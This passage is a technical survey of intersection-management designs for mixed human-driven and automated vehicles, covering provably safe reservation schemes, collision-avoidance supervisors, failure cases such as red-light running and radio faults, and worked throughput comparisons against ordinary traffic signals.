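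Removing left turns did not help everywhere. In a network with ten junctions without traffic lights and four with them, the collision rate rose at every share of automated vehicles, and at 80% it more than doubled, from 0.59% to 1.33%. A policy that depends on the traffic pattern it was trained on may do worse when that pattern changes.

Less traffic had a similarly uneven effect. When Fan reduced the number of vehicles by a quarter, to 5,911, most of the rates fell. The lowest was 0.12%, or about seven vehicles, at a share of 60% in the network where 12 junctions had no lights. At a share of 40% in the same network, though, the rate rose from 0.67% to 0.82%. The tables give no margins of error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

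Some collisions remain under Fan's learned policy because it has no rule about conflicts or distances, only a penalty for collisions that discourages them without ruling them out. Fan's cars also had no control over collisions between two human drivers, whose behavior the training does not change. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues' manager lets a human driver in only when there is no conflict, and an automated car only when there is at most one, which the car has to avoid by timing its arrival. Faris's program sets a minimum distance and penalizes plans that fall short of it.

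## Guaranteeing safety when human behaviour is uncertain

To rule out collisions, a designer must first specify everything a human driver might do. This specification, called the driver model, usually consists of limits, such as a maximum speed, a longest reaction time and a minimum braking rate, plus a few rules, such as stopping at a red light. The guarantee is that two vehicles will never be in the same collision area at the same time, for any behaviour the model allows.

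The safety guarantee applies only while drivers behave in ways the model allows. Allowing a wider range of behaviour covers more real drivers, but the intersection manager then has to keep more of the intersection free. A useful design also needs some assurance that traffic keeps moving, because a manager could prevent collisions by making every car wait forever.

### The driver who can no longer stop

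Much of the difficulty comes from drivers who are too close to the junction to stop when their light changes. A vehicle with speed v, reaction time t and braking rate b needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2b)

The table applies this to a car 5 metres long approaching a junction 25 metres across at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour). The reaction times and braking rates are illustrative. The last column gives the time the car needs to leave the junction if it is just inside its stopping distance and drives on at the same speed.

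| Driver | Reaction | Braking | Stopping distance | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 s | 3 m/s² | 60 m | 6.0 s |
| Automated | 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 22 m | 3.5 s |

The human driver has to cover 60 metres of road, 25 metres of junction and the car's own length, a total of 90 metres, which takes 6 seconds. The changeover formula for ordinary signals also gives 6 seconds, split into 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of red clearance, because it uses the same reasoning. But the formula assumes that everyone approaches at the same speed. A driver travelling at 5 metres per second who is just too close to stop needs 8.3 seconds, since crossing the junction alone takes 6.

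The car occupies each collision area only briefly. If a 3-metre area begins 10 metres inside the junction, a car travelling at a constant 15 metres per second enters it after 4.7 seconds and leaves it after 5.2. But the driver may speed up or slow down. If the car accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, it would arrive after 3.7 seconds, and if it immediately dropped to 10 metres per second, it would not leave until 7.8 seconds. To cover both cases, the manager has to keep the area free for about 4 seconds instead of half a second.

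Not knowing which way a driver will go multiplies the number of blocked collision points. At the one-lane junction described earlier, a driver who might go straight on, left or right blocks 14 of the 24 points, and each stays blocked until the car has passed it or clearly taken another path.

### Permissions and lights that work together

In *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Hsieh and Kumar (2018) built a complete design around human drivers whose behaviour is uncertain and proved it safe. They modelled human-driven and automated vehicles differently. (This is a different paper from the 2018 study by Liu, Lin and colleagues, in which vehicles divide zones of the junction among themselves.)

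- **Human-driven vehicles** may change speed at any moment. They react more slowly and brake less hard, and their drivers read the traffic light but send nothing back. The model requires them to obey the light and to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front.
- **Automated vehicles** change speed only at the start of each short time slot. They brake harder, request a path by radio and may enter only with permission.

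An automated car that brakes as hard as it can endangers a human driver behind it. Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second with the values in the table. The automated car can stop in 19 metres, while the human driver needs 60, so they need a gap of 41 metres. If the automated car limits its braking to 3 metres per second squared, a gap of 22.5 metres is enough. The design therefore requires an automated vehicle with a human driver behind it to brake no harder than a human would. That vehicle then counts as human-driven for the car in front of it, so one human driver at the back of a line of automated cars makes the whole line brake gently.

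The rule also lengthens the distance at which such a car must prepare to stop. With time slots of 0.1 seconds, the paper's formula gives 61.5 metres plus an allowance for the car's length, nearly three times the 22 metres in the table. The radio link must reach at least that far. The model does not include pedestrians, so it does not cover what the automated car should do if a child runs into the road and only full braking would help.

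An intersection manager directs automated vehicles, and a signal controller directs human drivers. If the two worked separately, a driver could see a green light while the manager gave an automated car a path across the driver's. They therefore go through the same steps in each time slot.

1. The manager collects positions and speeds by radio from automated vehicles and from roadside sensors for human-driven ones. It works out the path of a human-driven car from its turn signal.
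2. Every existing permission stays in force until the vehicle has left the junction.
3. The manager lists the *uncertain* drivers, meaning those who have a green light and might be unable to stop if it changed.
4. It takes the automated vehicles' requests in order of distance, nearest first. It grants a request only if the path crosses no path of a vehicle with permission or of an uncertain driver.
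5. It plans to admit a human-driven vehicle if that vehicle's path is free of such conflicts too, or if a permitted automated vehicle or an uncertain driver is behind it on the same path.
6. The signal controller shows green on paths where the manager plans to admit a human driver, and yellow where an uncertain driver remains whom the manager had not planned for. Otherwise it shows red.

The third step is needed because a traffic light shows the same signal to every driver who can see it. If the manager turns the light green to admit two human-driven cars, a third driver 50 metres away sees it too. At 15 metres per second this driver needs 60 metres to stop, so changing the light will not keep the car out. The manager therefore treats the third car as uncertain and refuses entry to any automated vehicle whose path crosses that car's.

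A permission covers a vehicle's whole path until the vehicle has left, and it does not specify any times. An automated car that gets permission 60 metres away closes every crossing path for about 6 seconds, although it needs each collision area for only half a second. Hybrid AIM and the collision-point timetables can let another car through during the rest of that time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case reduces throughput, but they ran no experiment to measure the loss.

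### How the proof works

The proof consists of four lemmas, or intermediate results, and a theorem that combines them.

The opening lemma covers an intersection with only human drivers. If conflicting paths never have green or yellow lights at the same time, and drivers obey the lights and keep a safe distance, no vehicles collide.

The lemma on automated vehicles assumes that the manager never gives two conflicting paths at once. Each vehicle plans several time slots ahead but carries out only the first slot of the plan, a method called *model predictive control*. The plan must leave enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front, or before the junction if the vehicle has no permission to enter. If a vehicle can stop in time at the start of one slot, braking at its limit ensures that it can still do so at the start of the next. It therefore has at least one safe plan in every later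 slot. The vehicle can pursue any goal, such as speed or comfort, because safety depends only on the conditions the plan must meet.

The remaining two lemmas show that the permissions never conflict, because the manager checks each new path against the earlier ones, and that the resulting light colours meet the conditions of the opening lemma. Together, the lemmas show that every vehicle stays safe as long as the assumptions hold. These include that no vehicle is within radio range when the system starts and that each arriving vehicle is already a safe distance from the one in front.

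Some details of the paper's method have to be corrected before it is programmed. The printed definition of uncertain drivers includes only those whose light was green one time slot earlier. Once the light has been yellow for a slot, the last of these drivers drops off the list while still approaching the junction, and the manager could give an automated car a path that crosses the driver's. Uncertain drivers have to stay on the list until they have left the junction.

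Another formula instead overestimates the stopping distance. It multiplies the reaction time by the speed limit rather than the car's own speed, so it gives even a stationary car a stopping distance of more than 22.5 metres when the limit is 15 metres per second. Because the light must not turn red while a human-driven car is too close to stop, a driver who waits at the line on yellow would keep the light yellow indefinitely. Using the car's own speed, with a small allowance for acceleration, would remove the problem.

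The model has a single limit for how hard human drivers brake, but a worst-case model needs two. The cautious assumption is that a human driver behind brakes weakly and one in front brakes hard. A driver who brakes at 6 metres per second squared in an emergency needs 19 metres less to stop than one who brakes at 3, so a following car that relied on the lower figure may hit the car in front.

### Fixing the order and leaving the times open

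Qian, Gregoire and colleagues, in *Priority-based coordination of autonomous and legacy vehicles at intersection*, object to timed reservations for human drivers because a driver can overrun any time margin. With the 1-second buffer from the earlier example, a driver who stalls in a collision area for 1.5 seconds is still there when the next car arrives. The intersection manager they propose therefore decides only the order in which vehicles cross.

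Each automated vehicle follows the order through *priority-preserving control*. Twenty times per second, it checks whether it could accelerate for one more step and then brake without entering a collision area out of turn, even if every vehicle ahead of it in the order immediately braked as hard as possible. If so, it may accelerate. Otherwise it brakes fully.

In the simulation, cars travel at up to 12 metres per second and brake at 4 metres per second squared, so they need 18 metres to stop from top speed. If a human-driven car has broken down in a collision area that an automated car is due to cross after it, the automated car can approach at full speed until it is 18.6 metres away. It has to brake at that point because another time step at full speed would take it 0.6 metres further. It then waits for as long as the breakdown lasts.

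Human drivers do not know the order, so the manager has to admit them in ways that do not depend on their knowing it. The proof requires them only to stay on their path, keep a safe distance from the car in front and obey the light. A human driver may enter in two situations.

- **Alone:** the driver gets the last place in the order, and every earlier vehicle either is on the same path or has already passed the point where the paths meet. The driver can then speed up, slow down or stop without meeting an earlier vehicle, and all later automated vehicles wait.
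- **Behind an automated vehicle:** the driver belongs to a *virtual platoon*, a group on one path with consecutive places in the order and an automated vehicle at its head. When the leader slows to let another car cross first, the drivers behind it have to slow down too.

A driver who falls 30 metres behind the leader creates no danger, because vehicles later in the order wait for the whole group to pass. But in a white phase, the gap ahead of such a driver may already be assigned to a group from the crossing road.

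Qian and colleagues tested the method by simulating a junction with three lanes on each of four roads, where human drivers sometimes braked to a halt for no reason. In a run with 88% automated vehicles, a human-driven car stopped inside the junction and no other vehicle hit it. A single run proves little, but the result was consistent with the proof. In separate ten-minute simulations, having 5% human drivers did not noticeably increase average travel time.

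Liu and colleagues criticise the case where an automated car without permission stands at the front of a lane, so the human driver behind it cannot move even with a green light. Qian and colleagues mention this case themselves and note that the light need not turn red, because the automated car already blocks the lane. Waiting behind the car is safe, but an impatient driver who sees green may pull out and overtake, and the proof rests on the assumption that drivers don't overtake.

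The newer design reduces the problem by granting the nearest automated vehicles' requests first and linking the green light to the manager's plan. The problem can still occur where a lane allows several directions. Liu and colleagues say that a vehicle with permission can get stuck behind one without it, as may happen when an automated car is waiting for permission to go straight on and the driver behind has a free path to the right. Single-direction lanes would prevent this, but with the loss of capacity that Sharon and Stone measured.

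### Taking over from the driver at the last moment

In another line of research, people drive as they like and a computer intervenes only when a collision would otherwise become unavoidable. According to *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling*, such a *supervisor* must leave the driver alone whenever the driver's action would still leave a safe way to continue, and always have a safe command ready when it takes over.

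*Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (Ahn and Del Vecchio, 2016) describes a supervisor that repeats one calculation ten times per second. It collects each car's position, speed and pedal input, and predicts where the cars will be a tenth of a second later if the drivers carry on. It then checks whether some plan of accelerating and braking could still keep the cars apart from that predicted state. If so, the drivers stay in control and the supervisor stores the plan. If not, it applies the plan it stored in the previous step. That plan was safe when the supervisor calculated it, so the rest of it is still safe a tenth of a second later, and the supervisor always has a safe plan to apply.

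The check is a job-shop scheduling problem, with vehicles as the jobs and collision areas as the machines. Each vehicle can reach an area earliest by accelerating fully and latest by braking fully. The program looks for entry times that keep the cars apart and minimise the worst lateness, which is the longest time by which any car misses its latest entry time. The cars can carry out the schedule if the result is zero; otherwise, at least one car would have to enter later than its brakes allow.

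Latest times exist because the model gives every car a minimum speed. Without a minimum speed, the supervisor could always solve the problem by stopping every car before the junction.

Two cars on crossing roads show when a supervisor has to act. Suppose each is the same distance d from a 5-metre collision area, which already allows for the length of a car, and can drive at any speed between 8 and 10 metres per second. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that they can change speed instantly. If one car goes first at full speed, it clears the area after d/10 + 0.5 seconds. The other must not arrive before then, and the latest it can arrive is after d/8 seconds. A safe schedule therefore exists only if

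d / 8 ≥ d / 10 + 0.5

which holds at 20 metres or more. If both drivers keep going at 10 metres per second, the supervisor has to slow one of them when they reach 20 metres. With a third car on another crossing path through the same area, it has to act at 40 metres.

Errors in measuring the cars' positions move this point much further out. If every position could be wrong by 3 metres, the first car might be further away than it seems and the second one nearer, so the supervisor would have to act at 47 metres instead of 20. The narrow range of speeds exaggerates the effect, but a supervisor that waits until the last moment always depends heavily on accurate data.

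### Why the check is hard

In 2012, Colombo and Del Vecchio turned collision avoidance into a scheduling problem for a junction with a single collision area. Even with one area, twelve vehicles can cross in about 479 million orders. With several areas, each vehicle's times at one area also limit its times at the next. This is a job-shop scheduling problem, which is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Real acceleration complicates the problem further by making the equations nonlinear.

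Ahn and Del Vecchio therefore solve two simpler problems, one optimistic and one cautious, to narrow down whether a safe schedule exists. The optimistic problem assumes cars can change speed instantly. If no safe schedule exists even for these cars, a collision is certain. The cautious problem uses realistic acceleration but requires every car to drive through the junction at full throttle. If a safe schedule exists under this restriction, real cars can follow it. If only the optimistic problem has a solution, it remains unknown whether real cars have a safe schedule. The supervisor relies on the cautious problem and takes over in such cases, so it may interrupt a driver who could still have avoided a crash, but it will not miss a case where a crash was unavoidable. Ahn and Del Vecchio also calculated a bound on the error, which amounts to treating the collision areas as larger than they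 are.

Ahn and Del Vecchio tested the method in simulation on a layout designed to represent 20 of the most crash-prone places in Massachusetts. With 20 vehicles and 48 collision areas, each step took at most 0.05 seconds, half the time available. The simulation had only one vehicle per lane, and the model ignores rear-end collisions. A supervisor that brakes a car in real traffic could cause one, so a usable version needs to account for the vehicles behind that car. Ahn and Del Vecchio suggest scheduling only the first car in each lane and having the others keep a safe distance.

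### Drivers the supervisor cannot control

Many cars will lack the equipment that lets a supervisor take over. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (Ahn, Rizzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a supervisor that can measure the position and speed of these cars but not command them. It calculates the earliest time each could enter the junction and the latest time it could leave, and schedules the controlled vehicles outside that interval. This interval is called *inserted idle time*, a term from factory scheduling.

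The idle time depends almost entirely on the driver model. In the simulations, uncontrolled drivers could accelerate or brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, a fifth of the limit for controlled cars. Ignoring air drag and measurement error, an uncontrolled car travelling at 8 metres per second, 50 metres from a 5-metre junction, could enter after 5.4 seconds at the earliest and leave after 10.0 seconds at the latest. The supervisor therefore reserves the junction for 4.6 seconds, although the crossing takes 0.6 seconds at steady speed.

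With the controlled cars' limit of 2.5 metres per second squared, the same car could enter after 4.1 seconds or still be inside after 33, because it might slow to the model's minimum speed of 1.39 metres per second. The supervisor would have to reserve 29 seconds for one driver. If the driver were allowed to stop, the interval would have no end. The interval shrinks as the car approaches and the supervisor recalculates it, but these simulations still depend heavily on the small limit assumed for human drivers, which a driver braking at an ordinary 3 metres per second squared would far exceed.

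Ahn and colleagues compared an exact supervisor with a faster, approximate one that assumes the same maximum crossing time for every controlled car. With four controlled and two uncontrolled vehicles, the exact version took up to 0.067 seconds per step and the approximate one up to 0.011 seconds. In that simulation, the approximate version did not intervene more often than the exact one. With twelve controlled vehicles, the exact version could not finish within the 0.1 seconds available, while the approximate one took at most 0.033 seconds.

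A narrower prediction of the driver's behaviour would shorten the idle time. In *Development and experimental validation of a semi-autonomous cooperative active safety system*, Verma and Del Vecchio studied one automated and one human-driven car, and modelled the driver as switching between modes depending on their decisions. If a controller could be sure that the driver in the example above was slowing down, the car could not enter before 6.25 seconds, and the idle time would fall from 4.6 to 3.75 seconds. This saving requires the controller to detect quickly when the driver changes their mind.

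Some supervisors have run on real vehicles. *Cooperative Collision Avoidance at Intersections* (Hafner, Cunningham and colleagues, 2013) reports a test-track trial with two full-sized cars linked by radio. The method allowed for communication delays and took over only when necessary to prevent a crash. *Automated Vehicle-to-Vehicle Collision Avoidance at Intersections* describes related work by the same researchers, in which Toyota's technical centre in Michigan took part. Ahn and colleagues used three model cars on a 6-metre-square test floor, two under the exact supervisor and one with a human operator. All of these tests are much smaller than the 20-vehicle simulation.

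A supervisor must also be able to control the brakes and accelerator of human-driven cars. Liu and colleagues see this as a practical obstacle, because most of these cars do not support it.

### Drivers who break the rules

Every design that relies on lights assumes that drivers stop at red. If the model allowed for red-light running, the manager could not rely on a red light to stop anyone, so it could not send an automated vehicle across the path of any approaching human driver. Designers therefore leave red-light running out of the model. If one human driver in 10,000 ran the light at a junction that 20,000 of them use each day, the safety guarantee would not cover two crossings a day, though most of these would probably meet no other vehicle.

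The manager could try to react when it sees that a driver is not stopping, but it has little time. At 15 metres per second, with emergency braking of 6 metres per second squared, a driver can still stop from 18.75 metres before the line, so the manager cannot confirm a violation until the car passes that point. If a 3-metre collision area begins 3 metres beyond the line, the car reaches it 1.45 seconds later. An automated car due at the same moment is 21.75 metres away, exactly its stopping distance in the table. If it is due up to half a second earlier, it can neither stop in time nor clear the area before the other car arrives. Detection and radio delays leave even less time to react.

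An ordinary signal has the same weakness, but its red clearance protects against drivers who enter just after the light changes, and cars waiting on the crossing road start from a standstill, whereas a reservation system can send automated cars through at full speed during any part of the red. The design by Liu and colleagues helps drivers who are too close to stop by keeping the light yellow until they are through. A supervisor could stop a driver who ignores the light, provided that the car has the necessary equipment.

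Drivers can also break the model's assumptions by taking an unexpected path. Liu and colleagues rely on turn signals, which people forget to use or leave on by mistake. Qian and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each direction its own lane, although a driver may still turn from the wrong lane. Hybrid AIM treats every permitted path from a lane as possible, so it tolerates a forgotten turn signal but not an illegal turn.

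### Radio, clocks and power

Losing a message is usually harmless before a vehicle has permission, because the vehicle then slows down and waits. Liu and colleagues nevertheless assume that automated vehicles always stay connected, and their following distances depend on this. A vehicle identifies other automated vehicles by radio, so it treats one whose radio has failed as a human-driven car, which is assumed to brake less hard. For example, an automated car travelling at 15 metres per second may approach another travelling at 10. If the car in front is assumed to brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 5 metres, plus an allowance for the car's length. If the car in front can brake at 6, the safe gap is about 11 metres, plus the same allowance. Assuming that any vehicle ahead that is not transmitting might brake hard solves this problem, but it also requires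 longer gaps behind human drivers.

Timed reservations also need accurate clocks. With a buffer of 0.2 seconds for each automated car, as in the earlier example, two cars at the closest permitted spacing leave a collision area empty for 0.4 seconds between them. If the first car's clock is half a second slow, it is still in the area when the second arrives, and neither car detects the error beforehand. The designs by Liu and by Qian avoid this problem because their permissions contain no times. They do need recent position data, because at 15 metres per second a position that is half a second old is off by 7.5 metres.

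False messages are harder to deal with than missing ones. Someone who requests crossings for nonexistent cars can fill the junction with empty reservations, which wastes time but doesn't cause a crash. Under Hybrid AIM's counting rule, however, a single false request is dangerous because it can balance the count for a lane and hide a human driver. With a supervisor, a false position could make another car brake. Digital signatures can show who sent a message but not whether its content is true, so the manager would also have to compare each message with what its own sensors detect.

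A power cut can disable the lights, the sensors and the manager together. Stopping when in doubt prevents collisions at a single junction, but when the same fault affects many junctions, waiting cars can block a whole district. Some of Waymo's cars added to the congestion in this way during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Automated cars that depended on reservations would need a fallback such as the four-way stop. Human drivers around them would be taking turns by eye, and none of the proofs that rely on lights covers that behaviour.

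Restarting after a power cut is also a problem, because the proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that no vehicle is in radio range at the start, whereas a junction that has just regained power may have queues on every approach and cars in the middle. The manager would first have to show red on all sides and refuse every request until the junction was empty and its sensors had found every waiting vehicle.

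## What the safety margins cost in throughput

Safety margins reduce an intersection's capacity in four ways. A human-driven car needs a longer buffer at every collision point, and the manager may have to close points on paths the driver never takes. Detector range limits how far ahead the manager can grant reservations. Where human drivers need traffic lights, the intersection stands idle for several seconds at each phase change. Most studies report only the combined effect of these four.

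### Four separate costs

In the earlier example, a car that occupies a collision area for 0.67 seconds closes it for 1.07 seconds if it is automated (a buffer of 0.2 seconds before and after) and for 2.67 seconds if a person is driving (1.0 second before and after).

If the manager doesn't know a human driver's route, it also has to close more collision points. At the one-lane junction with 24 collision points, a car going straight on needs six, but the manager has to close 14 for a driver who might also turn. Multiplying the number of closed points by the seconds each stays closed gives 6.4 for an automated car, 16 for a human-driven car on a known path and 37 for one on an unknown path. The buffer makes the figure for a human-driven car 2.5 times that for an automated car, and the unknown path raises it to almost six times. Throughput falls by less than these ratios suggest, because often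 no other vehicle needs the closed points and the manager can reopen them once the driver's path is clear.

The planning limit reduces capacity because it forces some automated cars to stop. With the 10-second limit from the Utah tests and a gap of 1.87 seconds between crossings, the manager can assign only about five places ahead. A sixth car has to approach without a reservation and may have to stop. If it then accelerates from the stop line at 2 metres per second squared, with the collision area 10 metres ahead, it occupies the area for 1.08 seconds instead of 0.67. If every car were automated and had to stop, a crossing that could pass 3,375 vehicles per hour would pass about 2,430. Parks-Young and Sharon varied the signal type, the turning rules and the automated share but not the planning limit, so their results do not isolate its effect.

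Phase changes waste time at any signal, whoever is driving. The fixed-time plans in the Utah tests had a 120-second cycle, with 7 seconds of yellow and red after each phase. Four phases in sequence therefore lose 28 seconds, almost a quarter of the cycle. All the cars in a phase share one such margin. A reservation system needs a buffer at every crossing, so its throughput falls more when the buffers grow.

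### Two streams that take turns

A crossing of two one-lane roads shows how buffers and phase changes compare. Suppose both roads always have a queue, nobody turns, and the manager sends one vehicle from each road in turn. Automated and human-driven vehicles arrive in random order, and p is the automated share. The average buffer is

0.2p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

Each gap contains the buffers of two vehicles, so the mean gap in seconds is

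0.67 + 2(1 − 0.8p) = 2.67 − 1.6p

and the capacity is 3,600 divided by this gap. It makes no difference whether the automated vehicles arrive singly or in clusters, because every vehicle's buffer counts once in the gap ahead of it and once in the gap behind.

For comparison, a signal with a 60-second cycle and 8 seconds of lost time has 52 seconds of effective green per cycle. With human headways of 1.9 seconds, it passes 60 × 52 / 1.9, or about 1,640 vehicles per hour. The last column of the table assumes that automated vehicles follow the car in front at 1.2 seconds on green, whether that car is automated or human-driven.

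| Automated share | Alternating reservations | Signal, all headways 1.9 s | Signal, automated vehicles follow at 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,350 | 1,642 | 1,642 |
| 25% | 1,588 | 1,642 | 1,809 |
| 50% | 1,929 | 1,642 | 2,013 |
| 75% | 2,455 | 1,642 | 2,269 |
| 100% | 3,375 | 1,642 | 2,600 |

Most of the gain from alternation comes at high automated shares. Raising the share from zero to 10% adds 86 vehicles per hour, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 440. The crossing reaches half of its gain only at a share of 71%. Each 10-point increase in the share shortens the mean gap by the same 0.16 seconds, but that reduction raises throughput more when the gap is already short.

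Delay at real junctions follows a similar pattern. In the full results for the Utah junctions in *Hybrid Autonomous Intersection Management* (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022), average delay at State Street under the actuated signal with reservations fell by 8.2 seconds as the share of automated vehicles rose from zero to 50%, and by 8.3 seconds as it rose from 90% to 100%. This is partly because human-driven cars at a red light block the automated cars behind them.

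Alternation has higher throughput than the ordinary signal once about 30% of vehicles are automated. If automated vehicles also follow at 1.2-second headways on green, the signal's throughput rises with the automated share too, and alternation overtakes it only at about 60%. The second comparison is fairer, because a car precise enough to keep a reservation can probably also follow closely.

The crossover also depends on which pairs of vehicles can use the shorter headway. If an automated vehicle can follow at 1.2 seconds only behind another automated one, with which it exchanges radio messages, the mean headway in random order is 1.9 − 0.7p², and the crossover drops to about 36%. At a share of 50%, the signal then passes about 1,810 vehicles per hour if the order is random, but almost 2,010 if the automated vehicles arrive in long groups. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy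 traffic* (2026) similarly finds, in simulations of car-following based on recorded trajectories, that the automated share alone does not predict the flow, which also depends on how vehicles cluster and how fast they travel.

### How much depends on the buffers

Nobody knows the right buffer for human drivers, and the result is very sensitive to it. The next table shows the result for different values of this buffer, keeping the buffer for automated vehicles at 0.2 seconds.

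| Human buffer | Capacity at 0% | Capacity at 50% | Overtakes the ordinary signal at | Overtakes the signal with 1.2 s following at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2,160 | 2,634 | Any share | Any share |
| 1.0 s | 1,350 | 1,929 | 30% | 60% |
| 1.5 s | 982 | 1,521 | 57% | 82% |
| 2.0 s | 771 | 1,256 | 69% | 89% |
| 3.0 s | 540 | 931 | 80% | 93% |

The first row is implausible because human drivers on crossing roads would have to pass the same point 1.67 seconds apart, closer than they follow one another in a lane. The 2-second row is nearer to the cautious designs. In the previous section's example, the manager had to keep a collision area free for about 4 seconds, which corresponds to a buffer of about 1.8 seconds.

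Even the longer buffers assume that human drivers can take turns without traffic lights. If each human driver instead gets a short green phase between two streams, which takes 7.1 seconds of junction time by the earlier estimate, alternation carries more traffic than an ordinary signal only when more than 81% of vehicles are automated. An intersection manager would avoid these separate phases by sending human drivers through in groups, which would make the reservation system work more like a signal.

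The example has a single collision point, so it leaves out the throughput lost when a driver's path is unknown. Boyles, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *Transit Demand and Routing after Autonomous Vehicle Availability*, estimate that loss for downtown Austin. In their simulation, an automated vehicle reserves only its own path, while a human driver takes up capacity on every path the driver might choose. Automated vehicles also react in 0.5 seconds and human drivers in 1 second, so automation improves throughput at traffic signals too. Reservations did much worse than signals when few vehicles were automated, and did better only once about 80% were. Boyles and colleagues expect this threshold to vary from city to city.

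Whether alternation ever outperforms the signal depends on the buffer for automated vehicles. When every vehicle is automated, the signal with 1.2-second headways needs 1.38 seconds of junction time per vehicle, and alternation needs less only if the buffer is below 0.36 seconds. Yang and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their all-automated simulations. Fixed phases began to outperform the collision-point timetable at 3.3 arriving vehicles per second when the minimum distance was 1 metre, and at 1.7 when it was 4 metres.

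Other published figures for automated traffic also imply buffers longer than 0.2 seconds. *Unconventional Arterial Intersection Designs under Connected and Automated Vehicle Environment* (2018) cites a probabilistic model in which a signal-free crossing without turns saturates at 1,667 vehicles per hour, hardly more than the ordinary signal passes. The mean gap at that flow is 2.16 seconds, which is equivalent to a buffer of 0.75 seconds per vehicle in the example.

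### Shorter headways or better scheduling

Automated vehicles raise throughput even at a signal, without scheduled crossings, because they follow each other at shorter headways. A study that compares reservations for automated vehicles with a signal for human drivers therefore combines the effects of shorter headways and reservations. In the first table, full automation raises capacity from 1,642 to 3,375 vehicles per hour. Shorter headways at the signal account for 958 of the added vehicles per hour, about 55%, and alternating reservations account for the other 775. When half the vehicles are automated, shorter headways at the signal give a higher capacity than alternating reservations.

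The gain in *Blue Phase*'s example with 23 waiting vehicles can be split in a similar way. Scheduling by collision points alone adds 4 vehicles to the number the green phase moves, doubling the lane capacity alone adds 7, and both together add 12.

Boyles and colleagues separated the two effects on real road networks. They simulated each network with human drivers, with automated vehicles at the existing signals, and with automated vehicles under first-come, first-served reservations. The table shows the average trip time in minutes. Demand is a percentage of the full demand in their data.

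| Network and demand | Human drivers, signals | All automated, signals | All automated, reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar and 38th Street, 50% | 3.11 | 1.75 | 1.16 |
| Lamar and 38th Street, 100% | 25.95 | 1.94 | 31.98 |
| Congress Avenue, 50% | 2.54 | 2.26 | 1.52 |
| Congress Avenue, 100% | 19.93 | 3.75 | 8.05 |
| Downtown Austin, 100% | 17.23 | 8.43 | 3.80 |

In downtown Austin, shorter headways saved 8.8 of the 13.4 minutes, or about two thirds. Shorter headways and then reservations each cut the remaining trip time by about half. On the two main roads at full demand, shorter headways produced the entire gain, and reservations then lost some or all of it. On Congress Avenue at full demand, automated vehicles had shorter trips with signals than with reservations. Boyles and colleagues write that reservations shortened trips there at every level of demand, which is true when the comparison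 is with human drivers at signals.

Downtown, most of the gain from shorter headways came from the first automated vehicles. With 25% automated vehicles at ordinary signals, the average trip fell from 17.2 to 12.8 minutes, while automating the last 25% of vehicles saved only one more minute. By the study's formula, a 25% share raises lane capacity by only about 10%, but on an overloaded network a small increase in capacity removes a large part of the queue.

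In *Simulation and Queueing Network Model Formulation of Mixed Automated and Non-automated Traffic*, Bailey (2016) measured the gain from shorter headways without any scheduling or radio link. The simulated road had one lane and one signal with a 60-second cycle. Automated vehicles reacted in 0.1 seconds, while human drivers took 0.8 seconds when moving and 1.6 seconds at a traffic light. Replacing all human drivers with automated vehicles increased maximum throughput by 22.9% when the light was always green, by 27.8% with 30 seconds of green per cycle, and by 60% with 10 seconds.

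When the light stays green, the throughput gain comes only from vehicles following more closely. Quick starts matter much more when the green is short, because human drivers spend a large part of it getting under way. Unconnected automated vehicles, such as today's robotaxis, could in principle provide both gains if they followed as closely and started as quickly as Bailey's simulated cars.

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic*, turn these effects into a formula for delay at a signal. Their automated vehicles exchange data and follow more closely the more of them drive in a row. Human drivers keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and a group with a human driver at the front needs 2 seconds to react and 3 seconds to reach full flow. The expected lost time per cycle is

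(1 − p) × start-up loss + clearance loss

because only a human driver at the front causes a start-up loss. With two phases and 4 seconds of clearance loss, the lost time is 11 seconds when every driver is human, 7.5 at a share of 50% and 4 when every vehicle is automated. These figures use a start-up loss of 3.5 seconds per phase, which follows from the paper's departure curve. The simplified version of the formula in print gives 6.5.

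If q is the arrival rate, c the flow on green, C the cycle length and R the red time, the average delay behind an automated leader is

c × R² / (2 × (c − q) × C)

When a human driver leads the queue, the start-up loss of 3.5 seconds effectively lengthens the red. For a lane with 720 arriving vehicles per hour and 30 seconds of red in a 60-second cycle, the paper's default values give an average delay of 14.8 seconds with no automated vehicles, 11.7 when half are automated and 8.6 when all are. Over the same range, the flow on green almost triples, from about 1,960 to 5,680 vehicles per hour. Delay falls much less because even an infinite flow on green would leave an average wait of 7.5 seconds at the red light. Shorter headways cannot remove that wait, but better scheduling can at quiet junctions.

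(The calculation corrects the printed probability for the longest group of automated vehicles, without which the probabilities do not add up to 1.)

Yue and colleagues report that the best signal cycle shrinks from about 220 seconds when 1% of vehicles are automated to 15 seconds when nearly all are, and that average delay falls from about 60 to 4.5 seconds. Their printed formula for the best cycle gives a negative number whenever some drivers are human, so in practice the best cycle is the shortest one that can still serve the traffic. A 15-second cycle is too short for pedestrians, who need 24 seconds to cross a 60-foot road. In their experiments, the share of green time affected delay more than the share of automated vehicles did, so a city could gain much of the benefit by retiming its signals.

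The estimated gain from shorter headways depends strongly on the headway a model assumes for human drivers. *MIXSim* (Haris and Roncoli, 2026) calculates the flow through a signal from the average time gap of the vehicles that want to make each movement. One of its examples uses time gaps of 3.0 seconds for human drivers and 0.9 seconds for automated vehicles. At 30 kilometres per hour, with 5 metres of road per stationary car, a lane then passes 1,000 human-driven or 2,400 automated vehicles per hour, a gain of 140%. With the common human headway of 1.9 seconds, the gain would be only 27%.

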